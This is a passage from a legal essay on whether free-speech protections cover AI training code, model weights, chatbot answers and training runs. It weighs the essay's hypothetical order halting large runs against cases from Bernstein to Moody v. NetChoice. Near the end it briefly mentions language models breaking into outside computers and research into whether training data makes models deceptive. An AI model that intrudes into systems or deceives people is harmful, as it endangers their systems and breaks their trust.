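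The claim would be stronger if Congress also charged developers for past training, for example by making every developer pay $1 billion for each large model it had trained since 2020, to fund safety research. A company that had left the business in 2022 could fairly compare itself to Eastern. That comparison would be harder for a company still selling those models, because Congress could say the charge was for a risk the company was still profiting from.

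## Whether code and model weights are protected speech

A developer challenging the order itself as censorship has to show that the order restricts speech. That is easy for a research paper and hard for a file of weights, and a publication ban could cover both. Courts have faced a similar problem with computer programs for thirty years, because a program is both text that people can read and instructions that operate a machine. The best-known case is Daniel Bernstein's, though it is much weaker authority than its reputation suggests.

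### Bernstein's encryption program

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein invented an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and two programs, and later wrote out the programs' steps in English. In June 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to export the paper, the programs or the English instructions. He sued in February 1995.

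In April 1996, Judge Marilyn Patel refused to dismiss the Bernstein case and held that source code is speech. *Bernstein wins, sort of* (Brockmeier, 2003) quotes a passage in which she saw no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French. Source code is the text of a program as a programmer writes it. A computer usually runs a translated version, called object code, made up of ones and zeros.

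In December 1996 Patel held that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. President Clinton had just moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, which wrote its own rules. Under the new rules, putting an encryption program online could count as exporting it. Anyone could export a printed book of source code without a licence, but needed one for a floppy disk with the same code. Patel struck down these rules too in August 1997.

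A Ninth Circuit panel upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* on May 6, 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers write source code for each other to read, much as mathematicians use equations, because it states a method more exactly than English does and lets colleagues test it. The government argued that source code is different because it can control a computer. Fletcher rejected this argument because it would also let the government censor talking once computers obeyed spoken commands, which she expected soon.

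Her ruling covered only encryption source code as cryptographers use it, under a licensing scheme that gave officials almost unlimited discretion. She said much software is surely not expressive, and she did not rule on object code.

Judge Nelson dissented. He regarded encryption source code as a tool for building an encryption machine and pointed out that most people who obtain it want to use it rather than discuss it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated his own rights as an academic, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

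### How the case ended

The panel's opinion lasted less than five months. The government asked for a rehearing, and in a short order on September 30, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of its judges.

In January 2000 the Commerce Department issued looser rules. According to Bernstein's *Bernstein v. United States*, the court then cancelled the rehearing on January 26 and sent the case back to Patel on April 11.

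Bernstein also challenged the new rules. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer assured the court that officials did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. Judge Patel relied on such assurances and ended the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. She said Bernstein could return if the government ever threatened to enforce them against him, according to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* lists the government as the winner because she held that Bernstein lacked standing.

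The Ninth Circuit withdrew its own opinion, and the panel had not decided whether object code is speech. Later accounts often get this wrong. Mark and Scher, for example, write that the government withdrew the case before the Supreme Court could consider it, and that the panel refused to treat object code as speech.

A withdrawn opinion binds no court. Patel's rulings remain, but they do not bind other judges because she was a trial judge, and the rules she struck down have long since ceased to apply. So California, where most large AI developers are based, has lost the best-known ruling on code from its own federal appeals court. A developer can still quote Fletcher's reasoning, and a judge may find it persuasive.

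### Junger's website and Corley's DVD program

Two other appeals courts have protected code in decisions that still stand.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export the printed textbook but required a licence for the programs. The trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that people overwhelmingly export encryption code for what it does rather than to communicate an idea.

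In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three nearby states, disagreed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In a comment that appears in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, Junger later pointed out that his case, not Bernstein's, had become the leading one.

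*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how much the government can still regulate code, even when it is speech. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. Film studios sued him under a 1998 law against distributing such tools. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, agreed with Corley that DeCSS was speech, noting that a recipe is still speech even though the cook needs an oven, and it did not limit this to source code.

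Corley still lost. The court upheld an order to take the program down because the order was directed at what DeCSS did to DVDs, not at the information it conveyed to a reader. Unlike a recipe, which has no effect until someone decides to cook, a program can run at the click of a mouse. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than needed.

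Corley could still write an article explaining how DeCSS worked. A developer under a publication ban might likewise be free to describe its training method but not to release the model.

### Files for printing guns

The latest appeals ruling on code is less favorable to people who publish it. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that allow anyone with a 3D printer to make a plastic pistol. In 2013 the State Department made it take the files down, and the two sides settled the resulting lawsuit in 2018. That year New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not a licensed gun manufacturer, and the company sued again.

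The Third Circuit ruled unanimously against Defense Distributed in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* on February 12, 2026. Judge Krause accepted that the First Amendment covers some code, but not purely functional code that nobody uses or intends to use to express anything. The company therefore had to allege facts showing that people used its files to communicate ideas. According to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*, the judges found the complaint too short on detail and upheld its permanent dismissal.

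In April, the Third Circuit refused to rehear its ruling upholding New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files (Knapp, 2026). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers all communicative code or only code with further signs of expression. The company argues that appeals courts now disagree. Its argument has some merit, because *Junger* protects source code as a kind of writing, whereas the Third Circuit considers how people use the particular files.

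The two approaches probably lead to the same result for training code, since a developer could easily show that engineers read each other's code. The choice between them would matter much more for weights, which hardly anybody reads.

### From a research paper to a model's answers

Suppose the example developer wants to publish a new training method. It has written a paper and Python training code, compiled part of the code into object code, trained a model, and let the public ask the model questions. For each of these, a court would ask who is communicating what to whom.

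| Item | Who communicates what to whom | Protected as speech? |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Researchers explain a method to other researchers | Yes |
| Python training code | Programmers show other programmers exactly how the method works, and also instruct a machine | Probably |
| Compiled code | Mainly a programmer instructing a machine | Unsettled, and it depends on the use |
| Weights | Usually nobody communicates with a human reader | Probably not by themselves |
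| Answers | The model's words reach a user, but it is disputed whose message they are | Unsettled |

The paper would be protected even if the method it described were dangerous, though the government could try to show a strong enough reason to suppress it. Fletcher distinguished stopping the export of products from stopping the flow of scientific ideas, which she wrote would "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment". Her opinion no longer has legal force, but few judges would disagree with that statement.

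The government could argue that a Python file is closer to a working machine than Bernstein's programs were. Fletcher stressed that a computer can't use source code until someone has translated it, but Python code is translated automatically when a user runs it. That difference probably wouldn't change the result, because *Junger* depended on whether programmers learn from reading the code, and they routinely learn from reading Python.

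Mark and Scher also point out that Bernstein was an academic, and that a court might see less reason to protect a commercial developer's algorithms because they are company property. But a company that publishes its code is speaking to other programmers just as a professor does. Mark and Scher's argument is stronger when a company keeps its code secret, because then nobody outside the company receives a message.

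Compiled code is a harder case for protection because almost nobody reads it, but that can't fully answer the question. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that video games are protected speech, and games generally reach players as compiled code. Designers use that code to tell players a story. A compiled training program has no such audience, because it produces a set of weights.

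### Do weights say anything?

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. People write, discuss and improve algorithms, and students learn them in graduate courses. Nobody discusses a model's weights one number at a time, and reading a trillion of them at one per second would take about 32,000 years. Even specialists largely can't explain what the numbers mean. Mark and Scher therefore think weights resemble object code, because both instruct a machine rather than a person.

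Some compare a model to a skyscraper, which has both expressive features and functional ones, such as lift shafts and fire exits. An architect's drawings communicate ideas to engineers and masons, but the city can still regulate the fire exits. Critics might answer that the comparison fails for a language model, because its function is to produce language.

Alan Rozenshtein reaches a similar conclusion in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He argues that courts protected source code because programmers use it to share ideas, and that weights don't serve this purpose. Someone who puts weights online is mostly distributing a working tool. His title rejects only a "general" right, which leaves room for protection in particular cases.

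One reply is that plenty of protected speech consists of numbers no human reads. A digital photograph is a long list of numbers, and a ban on sending photographs would restrict speech. But a photographer chose the picture, and the viewer sees it. A weights file contains no particular message in that sense, since the same file can produce an essay for a carbon tax or against one, depending on the prompt.

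Researchers have a better reply, because a scientist who claims to have found the part of a model that makes it lie might publish the weights so that others can check. The weights are then evidence for an argument, like a dataset attached to a paper. This is the kind of expressive use that the Third Circuit asked Defense Distributed to describe. This argument may not help the developer much, though, because the same file also gives everyone else who downloads it a working model, and *Corley* lets the government regulate that effect.

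The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Bernstein's lawsuit. After the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026, it argued that limits on access to AI models raise the same speech concerns as the old limits on encryption software. But it accepts that AI raises new questions and that real cybersecurity dangers may justify some regulation.

The comparison with Bernstein is not very close. He wanted to publish something he had written so that colleagues could read it. Anthropic kept the weights of Fable 5 secret and let customers ask the model questions, so the letter did not stop the company from publishing any code. EFF has a stronger argument when it says that people need access to such tools to express themselves and to learn. That argument concerns a model's users, so it could succeed even if weights communicate nothing.

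For an ordinary release, Rozenshtein and Mark and Scher probably have the stronger argument about the weights themselves. A court could therefore strike down a publication ban's restrictions on papers and leave its restrictions on weights in force. The government would benefit from writing the two sets of restrictions separately, because Fletcher's panel refused to rewrite the encryption rules line by line to save the lawful parts.

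### Whose speech is an answer?

A model's answers look much more like speech than its weights do. But it is hard to identify the speaker, because a model is not a person and has no constitutional rights of its own.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that a model's output can be protected speech even though the model itself has no constitutional rights. The company that made the model may have speech rights in the output. More importantly, they argue, users have a right to receive information and to use the model's help when they speak themselves.

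The right to receive information is well supported. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the American addressee's rights, so it did not matter whether the foreign sender had any. By the same reasoning, a user could object to losing a model's answers even though the model has no rights.

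Mark and Scher think this argument goes too far if it treats every useful sound as speech. They point out that a tree doesn't become a speaker because someone hears it fall. In *Lamont*, by contrast, a person wrote the propaganda and meant something by it. They would protect a model's answer when a person uses the model to express something, even if the model garbles the message, but they would not treat the model itself as a speaker.

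Peter Salib, a law professor, argues the opposite of Volokh and his co-authors in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Speech needs a speaker who has rights and is communicating something.
2. The model has no rights.
3. The developer built a system that can say almost anything and does not know what it will say next, so a given answer is not the developer's message.
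4. The user asked the question but did not write the answer, and often has no idea what it will be.
5. So no one with speech rights is communicating through the answer.

Salib accepts that people use models to speak and to learn, but he thinks these uses warrant weaker protection than courts give to speech itself. He is concerned that if a recipe for a deadly virus were protected speech whenever a model wrote it, a safety law requiring developers to prevent such answers might have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest.

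The third step is the weakest. Developers spend a lot of effort shaping their models' output on politics, suicide or weapons. If a company trains its model to refuse to praise terrorists, the refusal is arguably the company's own message, even though the company never saw the wording. The step is stronger for an answer the developer never thought about, such as advice on repairing a particular washing machine.

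The fourth step also has limits. If a user asks a model for a speech against a new tax, edits it and reads it out at a public meeting, the speech is hers. A law that stopped models from helping her write it would burden her speech, much as a tax on ink burdens a newspaper's.

A law forbidding models to criticise the president is a harder test for Salib's position. If nobody speaks when a model answers, it isn't obvious whose speech the law would suppress. Salib could cite *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), in which the Supreme Court held that the government may not discriminate between viewpoints even within unprotected categories of speech. But the message in that case came from people, teenagers who had burned a cross in a Black family's yard. The simpler objection to the law is that it would violate the rights of people who want to read the criticism, which is Volokh, Lemley and Henderson's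 point.

AI outputs include commands as well as answers, and an AI agent may send other computers thousands of commands that no human ever reads. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit refused First Amendment protection to a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, because the seller meant customers to follow its instructions mechanically. The argument for protecting an agent's commands is even weaker, since no person has to act on them.

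### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In a wrongful death case, a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to fictional characters. She sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the service. The companies argued that the First Amendment barred her claims because the chatbot's words were speech that users had a right to receive.

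In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the lawsuit continue. She agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the companies had not explained well enough why words produced by a language model should count as speech. They had mostly compared chatbots to video games and other protected media, and she wanted to know what made those media expressive.

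Conway refused to decide whether AI output is speech before the parties had produced evidence, though her ruling is sometimes cited as holding that it is not. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so she never returned to the question and no appeals court reviewed her decision. The example developer can still use the ruling to prepare its case, by gathering evidence about who chose what the model says and who uses the answers to express or learn something.

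The usefulness of that evidence would depend on the order. If officials seized the weights of the developer's existing models under a custody order, customers would lose answers they were already getting, and *Lamont* would give them a serious argument. A general order would leave those models running, so customers could complain only that they would never receive output from a model nobody had trained. That complaint is further from *Lamont*, where the addressee wanted mail that had already arrived.

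## Whether training a model is itself protected expression

A halt order would stop a model from being created, so the developer would have to show that the First Amendment protects training itself, not just finished weights or answers. No court appears to have decided whether it does, and few scholars have written about the question directly. Lawyers would have to argue from cases about very different activities, such as tattooing and marketing drugs to doctors.

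### Making speech as well as publishing it

The developer could argue that the government may not avoid the First Amendment by banning the work that goes into speech:

1. The First Amendment protects the process of making speech as well as the finished speech.
2. At least some of what a trained model produces is speech.
3. Training is part of the process of making it.
4. So an order that stops training restricts speech.

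The best authority for protecting the process is the Ninth Circuit's *Anderson v. City of Hermosa Beach* (2010). Johnny Anderson wanted to open a tattoo parlour in a California town whose zoning rules didn't allow them. The city argued that even if a tattoo was speech, injecting ink with a needle was not, and courts in several other states had agreed with that view. Judge Bybee rejected it, writing that courts had never separated an essay from the act of writing it, or a painting from the act of painting it. It didn't matter that Anderson charged for his work or that the customer had the final say on the design.

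The city also pointed to the risk of infection and said that Los Angeles County had only one inspector for nearly 300 parlours. The judges answered that the shortage of inspectors was within the city's control and did not justify a total ban. If training is expression at all, a court might likewise reject a government's argument that it had to halt training because it had too few experts to monitor the work.

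Appeals courts have reasoned similarly about recording. In *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), the federal appeals court in Chicago stopped Illinois from using an eavesdropping law against people who openly recorded police officers at work. The court said that banning a recording suppresses speech as effectively as banning its release. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Wasden* (2018), the Ninth Circuit struck down an Idaho ban on filming farm operations without the owner's consent.

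The government would probably concede most of this but deny that training creates speech in the way tattooing does. A tattooist produces a particular tattoo, while a training run produces a model that can generate text later if someone prompts it. That looks more like building a printing press than writing an article.

The developer could reply that a press adds nothing to the words it prints, whereas everything a model can write comes from its training. That difference is real, but it helps the developer only if the model's answers are speech, which is unsettled. Even in the tattoo case, Judge Noonan wrote separately that tattooing "may be purely expressive, not that it always is", according to the entry *Anderson v. City of Hermosa Beach* in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia. A judge could easily treat training the same way and ask what each run is for.

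### Deciding what a model learns

Another argument compares developers to editors:

1. Choosing and arranging other people's words is expression.
2. A developer chooses the text its model learns from and decides how the model should behave.
3. Through these choices, the model's answers express the developer's own views about what is worth saying.
4. So stopping the training stops the developer from expressing itself.

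The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) supported the first claim in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Texas had barred large social media platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. The Court compared Facebook's main feed to a newspaper's opinion page and to a parade whose organisers choose who may march. Facebook shows most of what people post, but in one quarter of 2021 it removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech under its own published standards, and the majority thought these choices gave the feed a message of its own. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the Texas law is valid, so this part of the opinion serves as guidance for lower courts.

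Civil liberties groups applied the idea to AI in June 2026, in a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The FIRE (2026) brief, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute joined, describes how Anthropic's employees choose Claude's training data and write a "constitution", a document of principles that the model learns to use when it evaluates and revises its own answers. The groups argue that Claude is following human editorial directions when it refuses a request, and that the government cannot order a company to remove such safeguards, just as it cannot tell a newspaper what to print.

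Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, similarly argues that a developer makes editorial decisions when it chooses which data sources to trust and how much of each to use. *A First Amendment Right Not To Use AI for Evil?* (Brown, 2026) quotes the posts in which she makes this argument.

Özden, a law student, argues in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* that training a model on a constitution is itself expressive because researchers keep making judgments about values, such as whether the model refuses too often or has become preachy. Özden relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Özden warns that if only a model's answers were protected, the government could force a company to train a propaganda bot, which the government would then run.

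These arguments fit an order to change a model's values much better than an order to stop training. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow uses of Claude that the company objected to. A general order to stop training above a computation threshold would not make the developer create anything or remove any safeguard, and it would not favour one set of values over another.

Critics would also doubt that a model's answers express the developer's views. Justice Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody*. She accepted that the First Amendment protects people who decide to remove certain political posts and then write an algorithm to find them. But she was not sure that any human being makes the choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool determines which posts are hateful. The majority did not address feeds that only give users what they seem to want. As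 The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) points out, Barrett was one of only five justices who joined the majority opinion in full, so a developer would probably need to persuade her.

Much of training looks like the situation that worried her. Programs filter far more text than any person could read, and models often grade other models' answers. The developer could reply that people wrote the principles those programs apply, which makes them more like the algorithm that finds political posts. That is convincing for a written rule, such as one against helping to build weapons, but much less so for the billions of web pages that a filter kept because they were not spam. (A company that takes its directions from executives abroad may have a further problem, since Barrett noted that foreign companies located abroad have no First Amendment rights.)

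Teaching a model the rules about conduct may also take only a small part of the computation. Suppose the example developer plans a run of 5 × 10^26 operations and would use 2% of it, or 10^25, to teach the model its values. If the order limits each run to 10^26, the developer can still teach those values to an existing model. If the order instead limits the total computation used to train a model, a developer whose existing model is already over the limit could not change that model's output about an election or a war, and its editorial argument would be much stronger. A government could avoid this by exempting small changes to existing models.

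Alan Rozenshtein doubts that weights are generally speech. In a post that Brown also quotes, he argues that if the First Amendment covered everything an AI does, the government could not regulate what will soon be large parts of the economy. But courts could protect some of what an AI does without protecting all of it. In *Moody*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that an organisation can be expressing itself in one activity and not in another. A law school, for example, is expressing itself when it teaches classes but not when it hosts recruiters.

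Özden thinks that a computation threshold would need only a rational basis, because it does not depend on the content of a model's output. That seems too generous to the government if training is as expressive as Özden believes. Hermosa Beach's ban on tattoo parlors did not depend on what the tattoos showed either, and the Ninth Circuit still required it to be narrowly tailored.

### Training as research

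A researcher might not claim to be saying anything during a training run, only to be finding something out:

1. People need to read and investigate before they have anything to say, so the First Amendment protects inquiry as well as speech.
2. Training is a form of inquiry, because it finds patterns in data that nobody had found before.
3. So an order that stops training restricts protected inquiry.

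The developer would quote Justice Kennedy's statement in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011) that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". Pharmacies were selling records of which doctors prescribed which drugs, and drug companies used them to plan sales visits. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug companies from using them for marketing, unless the doctor agreed. The state argued that the law regulated conduct, and a federal appeals court had described similar records as a commodity no more protected than "beef jerky". The Supreme Court struck the law down 6–3.

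The result did not depend on those words, which taken literally would cover a great deal of computing. Kennedy said Vermont would lose even if the records were a mere commodity, because its law let researchers and journalists use them but not marketers. He compared it to a law that stopped trade magazines from buying ink. A general order to halt training does not select among users in that way. Kennedy also repeated that rules aimed at commerce or conduct may burden speech incidentally.

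Scholars have debated a right to research since at least the 1970s. John Robertson, a law professor, argued then that a right to publish findings would mean little if the government could forbid the research that leads to them. He would still have let the government regulate methods that endanger other people. Steven Keane argued in 2006 against blanket First Amendment protection for scientific research.

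The Supreme Court was also cautious in *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), in which a man who wanted to visit Cuba to learn about conditions there challenged a ban on travel to the country. The Court upheld the ban and said that the right to speak does not include an unrestrained right to gather information. It reasoned that otherwise almost any rule about where people may go or what they may do could become a free speech question.

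A commercial training run is hard to describe as inquiry, because the developer wants a product to sell and the patterns end up in weights that even specialists can't read. The developer could answer that every large run is also an experiment, since nobody knows in advance exactly what a new model will be able to do, and that universities and drug companies also do research for money.

That answer is persuasive, but it would not protect every method of research. A biologist has no constitutional right to experiment on people without their consent, however much she might learn. Robertson's distinction would probably favour the government if it halted training because the finished model might attack computers. It would favour the developer if officials were trying to stop anyone from learning whether a new training method works.

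### Training as conduct with dangerous effects

The government argues that training is conduct rather than speech. A general order applies to a training run because of the amount of computation and the danger of the resulting model, whether the model will write poetry or forecast the weather. Any loss of speech is a side effect, as it is when a fire inspector closes a theatre. On this view, the order is an ordinary economic regulation and needs only a rational basis.

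One of two decisions that support this is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986), which concerned an adult bookstore near Buffalo. A sheriff's deputy had seen customers having sex there, and men had offered him sex for money. The county asked a court to close the building for a year under a public health law. New York's highest court refused because a closure would stop more bookselling than necessary.

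The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice Burger pointed out that every penalty burdens speech somehow, since a person who pays damages has less money for political advertisements. He said the First Amendment limits such penalties only if the government is punishing significantly expressive conduct or the law inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. Neither condition was met, because prostitution was not expressive and the health law was not aimed at bookstores.

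The other decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights, Inc.* (2006). Law schools had restricted military recruiters' access to protest the armed forces' policy on gay service members. Congress threatened to withhold funding from their universities unless the schools treated military recruiters at least as well as other employers. The Court upheld the law, holding that the First Amendment protects conduct only when it is "inherently expressive". The schools' conduct did not qualify, because someone who saw a recruiter interviewing students away from the law school could not tell whether the school was protesting or had run out of rooms.

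A visitor to a data centre could not tell whether the racks were training a chatbot or a weather model, or answering customers' questions, because they look and sound the same in each case.

The developer has a good reply to the point about observers, which is that a ban on typing novels would obviously restrict speech, even though somebody who watches a novelist type learns nothing about the novel. In the tattoo case, the Ninth Circuit said that courts ask what an observer would understand from symbolic conduct, like burning a draft card, but not from an activity that produces speech.

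The bookstore comparison is also imperfect. The bookstore's owners could sell the same books at another address, while a general order would stop a developer from training anywhere in the United States. The prostitution was also unrelated to the books, whereas a chatbot's output depends on its training.

Even so, the government probably has the better argument about most large runs, because it would stop them over what a model might do to computers or laboratories, not over anyone's message. The outcome would be different if that reason were false. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.*, Justice O'Connor warned against a city using a nuisance law as a pretext for closing a bookstore because of the books it sells. An official who halted a training run because the company's last chatbot had mocked the president would be doing much the same.

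Courts could also take a middle course by accepting that training is partly expressive and applying the more lenient review that *O'Brien* allows for conduct with an expressive element. A court would then give the order some scrutiny without requiring the developer to prove that training is the same as writing.

### A tax on ink

Even if training is not expression, the developer could argue that the order restricts something it needs in order to speak. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a state tax on the paper and ink that publishers used. Buying ink is not itself expression, but the Court held the tax invalid because it singled out the press.

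Minnesota's tax on paper and ink also fell on very few newspapers. The first $100,000 of paper and ink each year was exempt, so only 11 publishers paid, according to MTSU. About 97% of the state's papers paid nothing in 1974 and 1975, and the publisher of the *Star* and *Tribune* paid about two-thirds of the $1.8 million the state collected, according to the Tulane Law Review's *Constitutional Law*. Justice O'Connor wrote that the state would need an "interest of compelling importance" to tax the press differently, as quoted in *States forbidden to tax newspapers' ink, paper*, a news report on the decision.

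A computation threshold partly resembles the ink tax in the newspaper case. Developers need computation as newspapers need ink, and a limit of 10^26 operations might affect five companies and leave thousands of smaller developers alone. But the government could explain the threshold by saying that larger runs produce more dangerous models, whereas a newspaper that buys more ink is not more dangerous. In *Arcara*, the U.S. Supreme Court also read the newspaper case as one about laws that inevitably single out people engaged in expression. A limit on all large training runs may not fit that description, because it would also stop models that design materials or steer vehicles.

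The wording of the order could therefore matter a lot. If it covered only "large language models", it would single out systems that produce words and exempt equally large training runs for other purposes. The developer could then argue, with some justice, that the order singled out expression, much as a special tax on ink singles out the press. The government might have a good reason to start with language models, because they have broken into outside computers, but it would be safer to write the order in terms of computation or dangerous abilities.

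### Four training runs

How well the arguments work depends on what the developer or researcher is training:

| Training run | Making speech | Editorial choice | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Fair, if its answers are speech | Good for its values, weak for most of its data | Weak |
| Protein model | Weak | Very weak | Fair |
| Coding model | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Academic's small experiment | Depends on the model | Usually weak | Good |

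The developer's editorial argument is strongest for a chatbot, particularly if employees wrote down how it should discuss politics or suicide and checked that it does. Without records of who made those decisions, the developer would struggle to answer Barrett's doubts.

**A protein model** predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. The model's makers choose data for accuracy, not to express a view, so comparing them to newspaper editors doesn't support a free speech claim. But the predictions are scientific information, and the lower courts in *Sorrell* thought that even a ban on selling laboratory results would restrict speech. A researcher who wanted to publish the predictions would have a reasonable claim. The claim would be weaker if the model were mainly used to design new proteins for a factory, because the government could argue that it was regulating the factory's tools.

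The coding model learns mostly by trial and error (reinforcement learning), with tests that show whether its programs work. The developer chooses the tasks and may penalise cheating, but nobody selects the solutions or uses them to express anything. Programmers can share ideas through code, but a model that writes code only to pass a test is not doing that. This run would probably get the least protection of the four, and it may also worry the government most, because skill at programming carries over to hacking.

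An academic trains a small model, using perhaps 10^21 operations, to find out whether a certain kind of data makes models deceptive. A general order would not apply to her, because her run is a hundred thousand times smaller than the threshold. But if the government worried that her results would help others build dangerous systems and banned training at any scale that studies deception, the order would apply to her because of the question she was studying. The government could not say that it was only limiting the use of powerful machines, and she would have a much better free speech claim than a company with a $2 billion run.

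## How strictly a court would review the order, and the rule against prior restraint

If a judge agrees that a halt order restricts speech, at least in part, the government can still win if its reasons are good enough. How good they have to be depends mainly on whether the order restricts speech because of what it communicates and whether officials stop the speech before anyone hears it.

### Content-based and content-neutral rules

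A rule is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. For example, a ban on political billboards is content-based, but a ban on billboards above a certain height is not. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), a neutrally worded rule is also content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what the speech says, or adopted it out of disagreement with the message.

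Courts apply strict scrutiny to most content-based rules. Few survive, because the government must show that no less restrictive rule would work. Content-neutral rules face only intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech. A rule can survive this test even if it burdens somewhat more speech than necessary.

A general order against training runs above 10^26 operations looks content-neutral, because it depends only on the amount of computation. To show otherwise, the developer would need evidence that officials had some other reason for the order.

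### O'Brien's draft card

The usual test for rules about conduct comes from *United States v. O'Brien*. In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War, and a court convicted him under a law against destroying the cards. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It assumed that burning the card was partly speech, but said the government may restrict such conduct if:

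1. it has the power to regulate the conduct,
2. the rule furthers an important interest,
3. that interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression,
4. the rule restricts speech no more than is essential to the interest.

The government said it needed the cards to run the draft efficiently. It would have had the same need if O'Brien had burned his card to keep warm. (Later decisions read the fourth condition less strictly than it sounds, so it now means much the same as intermediate scrutiny.)

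In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the Court protected a man who had burned an American flag at a protest. The *O'Brien* test did not apply because Texas's interest in preserving the flag as a symbol of national unity was related to the message of burning it.

A judge reviewing a training ban could ask whether the government would still want to stop the run if nobody ever read the model's answers. It would if officials are worried about agents breaking into computers, but not if they are worried about chatbots misleading voters. In the second case, the order would probably face strict scrutiny even though its threshold is neutral.

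### TikTok and Texas

Two Supreme Court decisions from 2025 suggest that the government has a good chance of getting the easier test.

The TikTok law would have shut down the app's American service unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The U.S. Supreme Court doubted that the law directly regulated expression but assumed that the First Amendment applied. It chose intermediate scrutiny because the government wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users, a reason unrelated to the videos' content. Although the law named TikTok, the justices accepted that China's control over the parent company justified treating the app differently.

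TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data. The Court answered that the government had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, and that judges should give substantial respect to the government's informed judgment on national security and foreign policy. It also held that the law did not fail just because other companies collect data too or because Congress could have chosen a milder rule.

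The government also wanted to stop China from secretly changing what users saw, which is harder to call a content-neutral reason. The Court avoided the problem by finding that Congress would have passed the law just to protect users' data. According to the Free Speech Center's *TikTok v. Garland*, the appeals court had been ready to use a tougher test and thought the law passed that too.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Adults have a right to see most of that material, and the law applies only because of what the sites show. But Justice Thomas and five colleagues applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that Texas may keep such material from children and that the burden on adults was a side effect. Justice Kagan, dissenting with two others,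 thought a law defined by the content of speech plainly called for strict scrutiny, though she accepted that the law might survive it.

The government could argue that a training ban also targets something it may lawfully prevent, such as computer crime, and burdens speech only as a side effect. But the comparison is limited because adults in Texas could still see everything after showing identification, whereas a developer under a general order cannot train the model at all.

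The TikTok decision is also a limited precedent. The justices had to decide the case within a week of the hearing, and they warned against reading the decision broadly, partly because the technology was new. An American developer would also argue that no foreign adversary controls the company.

### A twelve-month halt under intermediate scrutiny

The government would easily show an important interest, since protecting hospitals and power grids from attack is at least as important as most of the interests courts have accepted. Mark and Scher cite the examples of highway safety, from *Craig v. Boren* (1976), and energy conservation, from *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980). The government still lost both cases because its rules were badly matched to their aims. The dispute over a halt would therefore be about the evidence and how well the order fits its aim.

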